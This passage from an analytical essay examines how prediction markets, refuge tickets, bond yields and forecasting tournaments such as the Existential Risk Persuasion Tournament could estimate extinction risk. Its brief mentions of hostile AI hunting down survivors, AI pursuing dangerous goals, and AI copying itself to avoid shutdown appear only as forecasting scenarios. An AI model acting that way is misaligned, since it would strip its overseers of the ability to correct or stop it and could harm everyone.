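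That error is small, and usually even smaller for contracts that settle within a year. Even if extinction had a 3% chance this year, and some event would remove the danger entirely, the event's price would be only 3% too high (9.3 cents instead of 9, for example). The error grows with the danger and the length of the contract. If traders see a 40% chance of extinction by 2060, and 10% if some safeguard is in place, they will pay one and a half times the safeguard's true probability. Traders who think extinction is impossible will pay the true probability. So the size of the error depends on the traders' estimates of extinction, which are what the reader wanted to learn from the price.

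Extinction doesn't affect the payout of a contract that has already settled. For example, a contract on whether a government passes an AI law by the end of 2027 pays in full even if AI kills everybody in 2035.

### Money tied up for decades

The price of a contract on a distant disaster can also be too high, because traders gain little by betting against an unlikely outcome and must wait years for the money. If a contract trades at 5 cents when the true chance is 1%, a trader who bets against it earns about 4% on average. That is 0.4% a year if the contract settles in ten years, and less than 0.06% a year if it settles in 2100.

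She could buy government bonds instead. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded that March, the economist Basil Halperin put the 30-year American interest rate at 2.75% after inflation. A trader who can earn that much elsewhere has no reason to correct the ten-year contract's price until it passes about 25 cents. For the contract that settles in 2100, the threshold is about 86 cents. Inflation, which these figures leave out, makes the bet even worse. The interest a trader gives up by betting pushes prices up while the payoff problem pushes them down, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

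An exchange could invest the stakes and pay traders the interest, which would remove most of the cost of waiting. But a trader betting against extinction would earn only 0.4% a year more than a bondholder on the ten-year contract, and she would lose everything if the exchange failed. If she thinks the chance of that within ten years is more than about 4%, she has no financial reason to correct the price. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the Future Fund, collapsed about three years after it opened. Interest also wouldn't help the person on the other side, who is betting on extinction and would be dead if it happened.

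### Optimists keep winning

A market is supposed to improve over time because good judges make money and bad ones run out of it. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on existential risk, argues in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* that this process fails for existential risks. People who exaggerate such a risk gradually lose their money, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until the catastrophe happens, and may lose nothing even then.

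Suppose the chance of a civilisation-ending war is 1% a year, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs half a cent. Someone who buys the contract every year would be making good bets if she could be sure of collecting, but she has an 82% chance of losing all of them over twenty years. In that case, an optimist who sold her the contracts because he thought the risk was one in a million would have profited every year. A trader who bets on rare but survivable events has the same problem over short periods, but she can bet on hundreds of them until her judgement shows, which is impossible with extinctions.

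Armstrong suggests a market in near misses: large meteors that pass between the Earth and the Moon, conventional wars that involve nuclear powers, and accidents with nuclear or biological technology. These happen repeatedly and leave people alive to be paid, so both optimists and pessimists would lose money when they were wrong.

Near misses are useful if people know how often one turns into a disaster. For asteroids, this can be estimated from geometry. A circle around the Earth that reaches out to the Moon has about 3,600 times the area of the Earth's disc, so roughly one in 3,600 of the asteroids that pass through it should hit the Earth, or somewhat more because gravity pulls them in. No such ratio exists for wars. India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and again in 2025, after both had tested nuclear weapons, and neither conflict turned nuclear. That outcome would be expected if the chance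 of escalation were 1%, and unsurprising if it were 30%. A bad year for near misses can also make the next decade safer, because people respond to them. Washington and Moscow, for example, set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis.

Real-money markets on smaller disasters already exist. During the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, Polymarket users bet more than $1.2 million on how far the fires would spread, how long they would last and what the political fallout would be, according to Aeon. People who win such bets are alive to spend the money, and the prices may help an insurer or a fire department. But to estimate the risk of extinction from these markets, a forecaster would have to extrapolate from disasters that kill a thousand people to one that kills eight billion, and that kind of extrapolation gave very unstable answers for terrorism.

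Others bet on large effects of AI that most people would survive. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two partners staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted American GDP per person grows by at least 15% in one year by the end of 2033. The stakes imply a 20% chance. But a dollar may matter less in a country that has suddenly become so rich. If MacAskill's side thinks it would be worth half as much, they should put the chance above 33% before accepting the bet. A market on this question also would not show what anyone thinks about extinction, because a person can expect explosive growth from AI and still consider AI safe.

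### Tickets to a refuge

Hanson's solution is to trade something that stays valuable almost until the end. In the Overcoming Bias post *Refuge Markets*, he imagined a shelter in a mine with years of food and power. It would always house forty expert hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs, and would open every six months for supplies and new residents. Organisers would auction tickets for the amateurs' places years ahead, and people could trade them. The ticket price would rise when a disaster looked likely.

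Ticket prices would also rise if people grew richer or more people wanted an unusual holiday. Hanson's answer was to pair each refuge with a resort that is equally basic but offers little protection, and to measure danger by how many resort tickets people would trade for one refuge ticket. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, on Overcoming Bias, he describes a cheap hotel near an airport with a refuge dug beneath it. He cites a $2 million shelter that could hold 36 people for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year.

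This ratio reflects the chance of a disaster multiplied by how much the refuge would help. Suppose a week at the resort costs $500, the chance of a disaster that week is 1 in 100,000, and a place in the refuge would raise the ticket holder's chance of surviving it by 30 percentage points. If she values her life at $10 million, she should pay an extra $30 for the refuge, which makes its ticket worth 1.06 resort tickets. If the refuge raised her chance of survival by only 3 points, she would pay an extra $3, the same as if the disaster were ten times less likely. The refuge would not help at all against a hostile AI that could dig people out of any mine, so the two tickets would cost the same however likely that disaster was.

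Hanson suggested selling places in several grades of refuge, some of which would protect only against mild disasters, so that the gaps between their prices would show how bad people expected a disaster to get. This would help estimate the risk of pandemics and nuclear winters, but not of anything that would kill people in every grade of refuge.

*Bets on an Extreme Future* adds that ticket holders need time to reach the shelter and that its staff must still honour the tickets when the holders arrive. One of Hanson's readers expected the powerful to seize the tickets if the United States and Russia were about to break off relations. Hanson replied that prices stay informative as long as staff have a substantial chance of honouring the tickets. He was most interested in tickets valid only if a government adopted some policy, such as a plan to cool the climate. Comparing their prices with those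 of tickets valid only if the government did not adopt the policy would suggest which choice is safer, and unreliable staff would spoil the comparison only if the policy changed how reliable they were. This is a good reply for comparisons between policies, but it doesn't show that the ratio measures how large the risk is.

### A panel of survivors

Traders on Manifold mostly use play money, so they lose little by tying it up until 2100. Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what alpha will we retroactively assign* is a clever attempt to use this. In 2100, a panel of experts will estimate how likely humanity was, as of 1 January 2024, to survive to 2100. Their estimate will be a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability with two numbers, alpha and beta. These work like counts of past successes and failures, so the average probability is alpha/(alpha + beta).

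The panel will know that humanity survived, which today's traders don't, so the rules subtract one success from the panel's alpha. If the panel gives an alpha of 4 and a beta of 1, which means an 80% chance of survival, the adjusted values are 3 and 1, or 75%.

This correction works if the panel has learned only that people survived, but by 2100 it will probably also know why. Suppose that, as far as anyone can tell now, the century is equally likely to be very dangerous, with a 50% chance of extinction, or fairly safe, with a 1% chance. The risk as judged today is then 25.5%. Survivors are more likely to have lived through the safe kind of century, so panels that have found out which kind it was will put the risk at about 17% on average. They will also be confident, so they will give large values of alpha and beta, and subtracting one will barely change the estimate.

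*Bets on an Extreme Future* proposes instead that people bet on how others will bet when they are closer to the event and know more. This resembles reciprocal scoring, in which organisers reward forecasters for predicting other skilled forecasters. In a market it only postpones the problem, because the last people to trade before an extinction have no reason to pay for a contract on it. Their prices will be too low, and earlier traders who predict those prices correctly will also price the contract too low.

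### Paying the believer first

The economist Garett Jones suggested a simpler arrangement in 2012. In the version in *Betting on bad futures*, Alice thinks the world will end in a year and Bob doesn't. Bob pays Alice today, she enjoys the money for a year, and she pays him back with a premium if the world still exists.

The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky in January 2017. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI with goals of its own has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. According to *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan wins if ordinary biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface, however badly things have gone otherwise. He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their own control, but not if somebody builds and releases an AI that then ends the world.

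The chance of doom implied by the bet depends on interest rates, because the money changes hands almost thirteen years apart. Yudkowsky receives $100 in 2017 and pays back $200 in 2030 if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, he breaks even if the chance of doom is 50%. If people can earn 2% a year above inflation, $200 in 2030 is equivalent to about $155 in 2017, and the break-even chance falls to 35%. At 3% it is 27%, and at 5.5% it is zero, because $100 invested in 2017 would double by 2030. Caplan himself calls it mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

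The bet therefore reveals very little about what Yudkowsky believes. A person who expected no catastrophe might accept it as a cheap loan if his bank charged more than 5.5% above inflation. Yudkowsky also wanted, playfully, to exploit Caplan's perfect betting record, which Caplan could keep only if humanity survived.

Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports a second bet on the same terms. He paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. Because the money doubles in under four years, the implied interest rate is more than 18% a year above inflation. If Colbourn could borrow from a bank at 10% above inflation, he would owe at most about $366. So his acceptance is better evidence of belief than Yudkowsky's, although he may have accepted partly to make a public point.

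Larger bets of this kind are difficult because they require collateral. Alice gains from being right only if she spends the money before the end, while Bob wants to be sure that she can repay him if the world survives. He can trust her with $500, but for $5 million he would demand that she set assets aside, and she couldn't spend those in her last year. The arrangement therefore works best for sums too small to affect any market price.

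Caplan adds that he has never met anyone worried about AI who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, and thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. That is a fair objection to someone who is nearly certain of doom, but a much weaker one to someone who puts the chance at 20% over the next ten years. She should be willing to pay only about 2.3 percentage points a year more than other people for a loan, which is too little to make credit card debt attractive. By her own estimate, there is also an 80% chance that she will have to repay the debt.

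### What investors seem to expect

Every long-term loan resembles Caplan's bet, since the lender gets nothing back if humanity dies out. Investors hold trillions of dollars in bonds and shares, far more than anyone will put into a prediction market. Some economists have looked for signs of catastrophe in the bond and stock markets.

In Overcoming Bias' *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, Hanson discusses a model by the economists Robert Pindyck and Neng Wang. They assumed that sudden shocks destroy part of the economy's capital and asked how frequent and severe the shocks must be to explain American share prices, interest rates and growth between 1947 and 2008. Their answer was a shock every 1.4 years, with an average loss of 4%. The chance of at least one shock that destroys more than a fraction L of capital within T years is

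1 − exp[−0.734 × T × (1 − L)^α],

where α, which they put at 23.17, sets how quickly large shocks become rare. This gives a 57% chance of a loss of at least 15% within fifty years. Hanson extended it to two centuries and found a chance of 1.6 in 100,000 that a shock destroys over half of all capital, and one in a hundred trillion that it destroys over 80%.

These tiny numbers depend almost entirely on α. Two other economists had estimated α at 6.27 from actual slumps. With that figure, Hanson found an 85% chance of losing half of all capital in one shock, and a 0.6% chance of losing 80%, which is about 600 billion times higher than before. The model fits the economy's ordinary fluctuations, and Hanson acknowledges that it would miss very large disasters that follow a different pattern.

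He also acknowledges that share prices would not reflect extinction, because it destroys the investors along with the assets. But he asks how likely extinction can be if almost nothing could destroy 95% of capital. Extinction need not destroy capital, since an engineered virus could kill everyone and leave every factory intact. Hanson challenges doubters to buy options that pay off in a huge disaster, but the formula for q applies to those options too, because they may pay in money that has lost its value.

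Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, prove a general version of his caveat. If a bond and a share both pay out in 2050, extinction before then would make both worthless. The risk therefore lowers their prices in the same proportion, and the ratio between them depends only on what investors expect if people survive. Investors' fear of extinction can appear only in interest rates, which reflect how much they will pay today for any future payment.

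Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made the case for looking at interest rates on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2023. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save, and people who expect to be rich have little reason either. Both want to spend now, so borrowers must offer more interest to persuade anyone to lend. Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule,

r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how much people discount the future, including for their chance of dying, σ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption, and g is the growth rate. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

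They then put forecasts of AI into a fuller version of the rule. They assumed that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution had a 2% chance of arriving each year at first, rising to 4%, and that it would cause extinction in 15% of cases and otherwise raise growth to 30%. The model gave a 30-year interest rate of 5.9%, against 2.8% without transformative AI. The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that investors either did not expect such AI soon or were making an enormous mistake. By March 2026 the rate had risen to 2.75%, according to Halperin, its highest in more than twenty years. He still thought it was too low for investors to widely expect 30% growth soon, though he admitted that interest rates were little help in telling whether they expected 5% growth or the present 2% or 3%.

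This is a good argument against the idea that investors expect an AI explosion within a few years, but we can learn much less from it about extinction. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance of transformative AI killing everyone from 0 to 100%, their model's interest rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%, so the rate could not show which outcome investors expected. The extinction probabilities that people argue about also have little effect on the rate. The table gives a rough calculation from the Ramsey rule for a risk of extinction spread evenly over thirty years.

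| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Effect on the 30-year interest rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | +0.03 percentage points |
| 5% | +0.17 |
| 20% | +0.75 |
| 50% | +2.3 |

In 2022 the actual rate rose by two percentage points, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks. Some forecasters gave AI a 25% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and others gave it 0.1%, but the rates their forecasts imply differ by only about 0.4 points, which is too little for anyone to find in the data.

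Rates also might not rise at all. People who fear a disaster they would survive save more for hard times, which lowers rates, so fear of a nuclear war could lower rates while fear of extinction raises them. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect depends on the kind of economic growth: if AI brings new products that people badly want, such as treatments for ageing, they may prefer to save for them. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) accepts that new goods could keep rates from rising in a boom, but maintains that expected extinction would still raise them. According to Blockworks, rates rise in the economist Caleb Maresca's first model because people rush to invest before AI takes over most work, but fall to near zero in his second, even though growth rises from 2% to 11%.

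The evidence about how people respond to mortal danger is mostly about threats to individuals. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Chow and colleagues reasonably use both findings to support their mechanism. They found very little evidence about threats to everyone at once, and their accounts of the Cold War surveys conflict. They wrote in the forum post that people who feared nuclear war saved less, but in the 2023 paper that such people saved more.

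Andrews and Farboodi looked for a direct reaction to AI in American government bonds around the time of 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Interest rates fell after the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The argument from the Ramsey rule implies that rates should have risen if each release convinced investors that transformative AI was closer. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus users expected general AI sooner.

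In the simplest model, the average fall means that investors lowered their forecast of annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points, where an extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. The second reading is hard to believe, because if the falls had all lasted, 30 releases would have lowered that yearly chance by nearly three percentage points, and few investors can have thought it was that high to begin with. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations unrelated to extinction. For example, AI may enrich people who save a lot, or, as *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues, investors may expect faster growth to make government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which of these explanations is right.

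Anyone who thinks investors are underestimating the danger can bet against government bonds. Chow and colleagues calculated that a rise of three percentage points in interest rates would cut the value of one fund of long-term bonds by about 60%. But a trader who bets against the bonds profits only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the money. If AI killed everyone suddenly, she would have paid to hold the bet for years and never collected. She could instead borrow money and spend it, which doesn't require anyone else to change their mind. But her borrowing would have no visible effect on interest rates, because private investors held about $17 trillion of American government debt when Chow and colleagues wrote.

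## Forecasting tournaments on existential risk

A forecasting tournament avoids one problem with bets on extinction, because the organisers can pay people for their forecasts now, while they can still use the money. But the organisers still have to decide which forecasters to pay the most. The Brier and logarithmic scores both need an outcome, and for a question about extinction by 2100, the organisers would have to wait most of a century to confirm that humanity had survived. If it hadn't, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

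### Scoring forecasters on one another's answers

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, suggested paying forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The method has three steps.

1. Organisers recruit people with good forecasting records and split them at random into two teams that work separately.
2. Each person studies the question, discusses it with her own team and predicts the other team's median forecast.
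3. The organisers compare each prediction with that median and pay more the smaller the squared difference.

The whole process can take days rather than decades. Suppose the question is how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years, and after a lot of research Anna concludes 500 million. She has to predict the median answer of people who forecast about as well as she does and can find the same evidence. If she has no other clue to what they will say, she should expect them to reach 500 million too, so her best strategy is to report what she believes.

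This reasoning depends on two assumptions. The first is that effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, because otherwise a hard-working team may only agree on a more elaborate mistake. The second is that forecasters have no better way to predict one another's answers than to use their own best estimate.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small game. Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if all three give the same number. They can say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say zero, nobody gains by changing her answer alone, and the same is true if all three say 100 million. The players can therefore win the same prize with little or no effort. Karger and colleagues rule out these outcomes by assuming that Anna always does the modelling and that Bob and Charlie know someone will. Bob and Charlie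 can then win only by doing it too.

When forecasters are paid for predicting each other's answers, a published forecast could lead them to repeat it instead of reporting what they believe. In 2022, superforecasters' median forecast for the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. Suppose a forecaster has since done new research and believes the risk is 3%. If she expects the others to stay near the old figure, she will earn more by answering 0.4%, and so will everyone else who has done the same research. The organisers could easily mistake the resulting agreement for knowledge of the risk.

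A shared bias causes a similar problem. A forecaster who thinks her colleagues are too relaxed about pandemics scores better by predicting their answer than by giving her own. Karger and colleagues reply that organisers should recruit well-calibrated people, since nobody will then expect the others to be biased. That is a fair reply for questions about elections or the economy, but nobody has a record of calibration on extinction, so a forecaster may reasonably suspect the others of bias however good their scores are elsewhere.

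They also consider a forecaster who finds useful evidence in an obscure article but ignores it because she assumes the other team won't see it. Large teams that share information reduce this problem. If each of fifty people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. This arithmetic works better for facts than for arguments, because the other team would have to be persuaded by an unusual argument about AI as well as come across it.

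In a randomised experiment, Karger and colleagues found that people under reciprocal scoring forecast as accurately as people whose pay depended on the real outcomes. Both groups did better than a third group that had no reason to be accurate. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people put in effort. But the researchers could check the answers to these questions, and effort usually brings people closer to the truth on questions of that kind.

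### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists. Of the specialists, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate, and the other 15 studied long-run risks in general.

Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only specialists. Later they joined mixed teams, which summarized the best arguments for high, medium and low forecasts. In the last stage, they read another team's summary and could revise their forecasts again. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between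 $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

There were also prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. On questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own probability and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the specialists would say. Their reciprocal score depended on those predictions. Someone who believed that extinction had a 30% chance could say so without losing money, as long as she predicted that most others would give a much lower figure. This protected unusual opinions, but it also meant that nobody earned anything directly for getting their own probability of extinction right.

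The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For AI alone as the cause, the AI specialists gave 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, lists the superforecasters' medians for each cause.

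| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 9% | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Biological | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Natural causes other than disease | 0.05% | 0.0043% |

The biological figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the institute's funders feared that public discussion of engineered diseases might help someone make one. Each figure is the sum of the medians for natural and engineered pathogens.

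The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were the most likely cause of a catastrophe but AI was the most likely cause of extinction. Their medians imply that about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suggests this is because a nuclear war or a pandemic would probably spare people in bunkers or on remote islands, whereas a hostile AI could hunt them down.

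In percentage points, the specialists and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, but the ratios between their estimates were similar. The specialists' median for extinction by nuclear war was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure, and for AI it was eight times as high. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and disease, which suggests that participants disagreed partly about how fragile humanity is, as well as about particular technologies.

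Alexander points out that both groups made sensible use of historical data where they had it. They gave similar forecasts of global warming. The specialists put the chance of a major natural pandemic by 2100 at 8% and the superforecasters put it at 4%, both reasonable given how often such pandemics have happened and how much medicine has improved. The groups differed most over events that have never happened.

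Some of the answers were hard to reconcile. Williams, who wrote up the more general questions with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster expected humanity to die out around the year 15,000 and 500 billion more people to be born before then. At the present rate of 130 million births a year, about 1.7 trillion people would be born by the year 15,000. The specialists expected extinction around the year 6261 and 135 billion births, about a quarter of what the present rate would give. Birth rates could fall, so the answers in each pair don't contradict each other outright, but many participants may have thought about the two questions separately.

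In the summer of 2022, Metaculus users put the chance of a similar global catastrophe by 2100 at 30%, compared with the superforecasters' 9%. Alexander thinks the Metaculus figure may be higher because the site is popular with rationalists who worry about such catastrophes. Both groups had good records on ordinary questions, so a good record alone isn't enough to decide which figure to believe.

### Why so few people changed their minds

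Discussion did not change either group's forecasts much. The organisers had hoped it would bring the two groups together, since the specialists could contribute knowledge of the subjects and the superforecasters skill in forecasting. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that the lack of convergence would be puzzling if the participants had weighed evidence as Bayesians should. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when a wrong forecast could not embarrass them for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

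Some participants blame the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the discussion was spread over 59 questions. He wanted to focus on a few, such as how suddenly AI might overtake people. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met. Others, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled waiting more than a week for replies and working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One reader noticed that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas, and 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

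The institute tried again over eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 22 people and AI as the only subject. Eleven were specialists worried about AI, whom staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists had recommended. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They exchanged arguments in writing and on video calls, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

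*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement was not just a misunderstanding. The groups also did not expect very different things to happen by 2030. Participants looked for questions whose answers would bring their estimates closer together, but they expected one of the best to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap. Both groups said they would revise their estimates if METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Economic effects and most measures of AI progress mattered much less to them.

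The worried group and the sceptics disagreed far more about what happens once powerful AI exists. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

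The two groups' forecasts were much closer over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery in that time. The sceptics' 0.12% forecast therefore greatly understates their concern about AI, though the thousand-year question covers far more than extinction.

These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and was readier to trust arguments with several theoretical steps. One commenter on the report thought that if such an argument does not persuade people with good forecasting records, it is probably too weak to rely on. The sceptics' records give their reaction some weight, but they earned those records on short-run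 political and economic questions. Long theoretical arguments are seldom much use on such questions, so the sceptics have had little practice at recognising good ones.

Alexander found it hard to follow his own advice about trusting skilled forecasters. Before reading the results, he put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He could think of no good reason to dismiss the tournament, but he thought some of the sceptics' arguments, as McCluskey described them, were poor. He lowered his figure to 20–25%, still several times higher than either group's median.

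The 2022 tournament also scored people on how well they predicted other participants' answers, but these reciprocal scores did not settle who was right either. People with high scores tended to give lower risks. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top-scoring fifth of AI specialists at 0.24%. Hadshar thinks readers could reasonably give these figures more weight if people who are good at predicting others are also good at predicting events. But the top fifth of AI specialists was only five people. The two groups were equally good at predicting the specialists' answers, and the superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. A high score may therefore reflect familiarity with superforecasters rather than skill at estimating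 the risk.

### The first answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (counting the parts of each question separately) had answers. These covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture and weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the superforecasters and the specialists were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

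The average participant did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that assumed present trends would continue. Those rules were hard to beat because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median probably beat the no-change rule, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

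These results only partly support the claim that tournaments produce accurate probabilities. Combining forecasts clearly helped, as rationalists would expect. But extrapolating the past trend would have predicted the 2024 price of hydrogen as well as the tournament did. Forecasters can't use that method for extinction because there is no trend to extrapolate.

The participants badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results language models later achieved on three tests, and to AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

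| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematics olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Alexander had already noted in 2023 that GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, reportedly cost $63 million to train, more than the superforecasters' median forecast of $35 million for the most expensive training run by 2024.

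Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million.

The institute also found that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of any long-run risk. These accuracy results therefore don't help settle the argument about extinction. A longer record might help, because 38 questions are few and most had nothing to do with how a catastrophe would unfold.

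### One mistake or many?

The errors about AI should damage the superforecasters' credibility more if they count as four separate mistakes than if they count as one. If the four outcomes in the table were independent, the specialists' forecasts imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' forecasts imply about 1 in 32,000. That would be evidence of 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists' view of AI progress.

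But the four outcomes were closely related, because rapid improvement in language models produced them all. A forecaster who misjudged the speed of that improvement was bound to do badly on every question. Each outcome alone favours the specialists by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, and if the errors had a single cause, the four together may not be much stronger evidence than one. On this reading, the superforecasters were badly surprised once, as any good forecaster sometimes is, and could correct the error by updating their view of language models.

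Another interpretation is that superforecasters' usual method works badly for AI. They tend to start with a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and adjust it cautiously. According to McCluskey, many of them saw the progress of 2022 as more of the hype that had led to disappointment before. This was a reasonable base rate, because people had been overselling AI for decades. But it was based on how people talked about AI and gave little information about how quickly the systems were improving. If superforecasters keep relying on such base rates, they will keep underestimating AI. The sceptics started by assuming that the world changes slowly, so their estimates of extinction risk might be too low for the same reason.

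The climate results show the risk of ignoring base rates. New energy technologies have often taken longer than their supporters hoped, and a forecaster who took this into account would have done better than the specialists. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate. They may simply expect fast progress in their own fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

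Fully correcting the forecasts of AI progress would remove only part of the disagreement about extinction. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225%, their earlier figure for extinction by AI, to 1%. The specialists' median rose from 2% to 6%, so it went from nine times the superforecasters' median to six times. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what such an AI would do, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about that.

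The questions that resolve in 2030 should help to decide between the two readings. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which the superforecasters gave 1% and the specialists 9%. If he has, the result will favour the specialists by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1. Others cover employment in rich countries and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services. If AI keeps beating expectations on tests while these figures barely move, the superforecasters will have been wrong about the technology but right that the world changes slowly. Large errors on employment and GDP would count against them much more, because better forecasts about language models would not have been enough to prevent those errors.

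### Twenty-five years ahead

There is a little evidence about longer-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists to forecast which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. He chose these subjects partly because they change slowly, which gave people a fair chance of forecasting 25 years ahead. The specialists did better than the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time.

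This counts against the view that all forecasts beyond a few years are worthless. It also suggests that specialists deserve more trust on some subjects than on others, and that their advantage in short-term forecasts helps identify those subjects. For AI, the specialists' better forecasts of benchmark scores are some reason to trust them. But Tetlock could check his forecasts against many countries, some of which did acquire nuclear weapons, and there is no comparable set of cases for human extinction.

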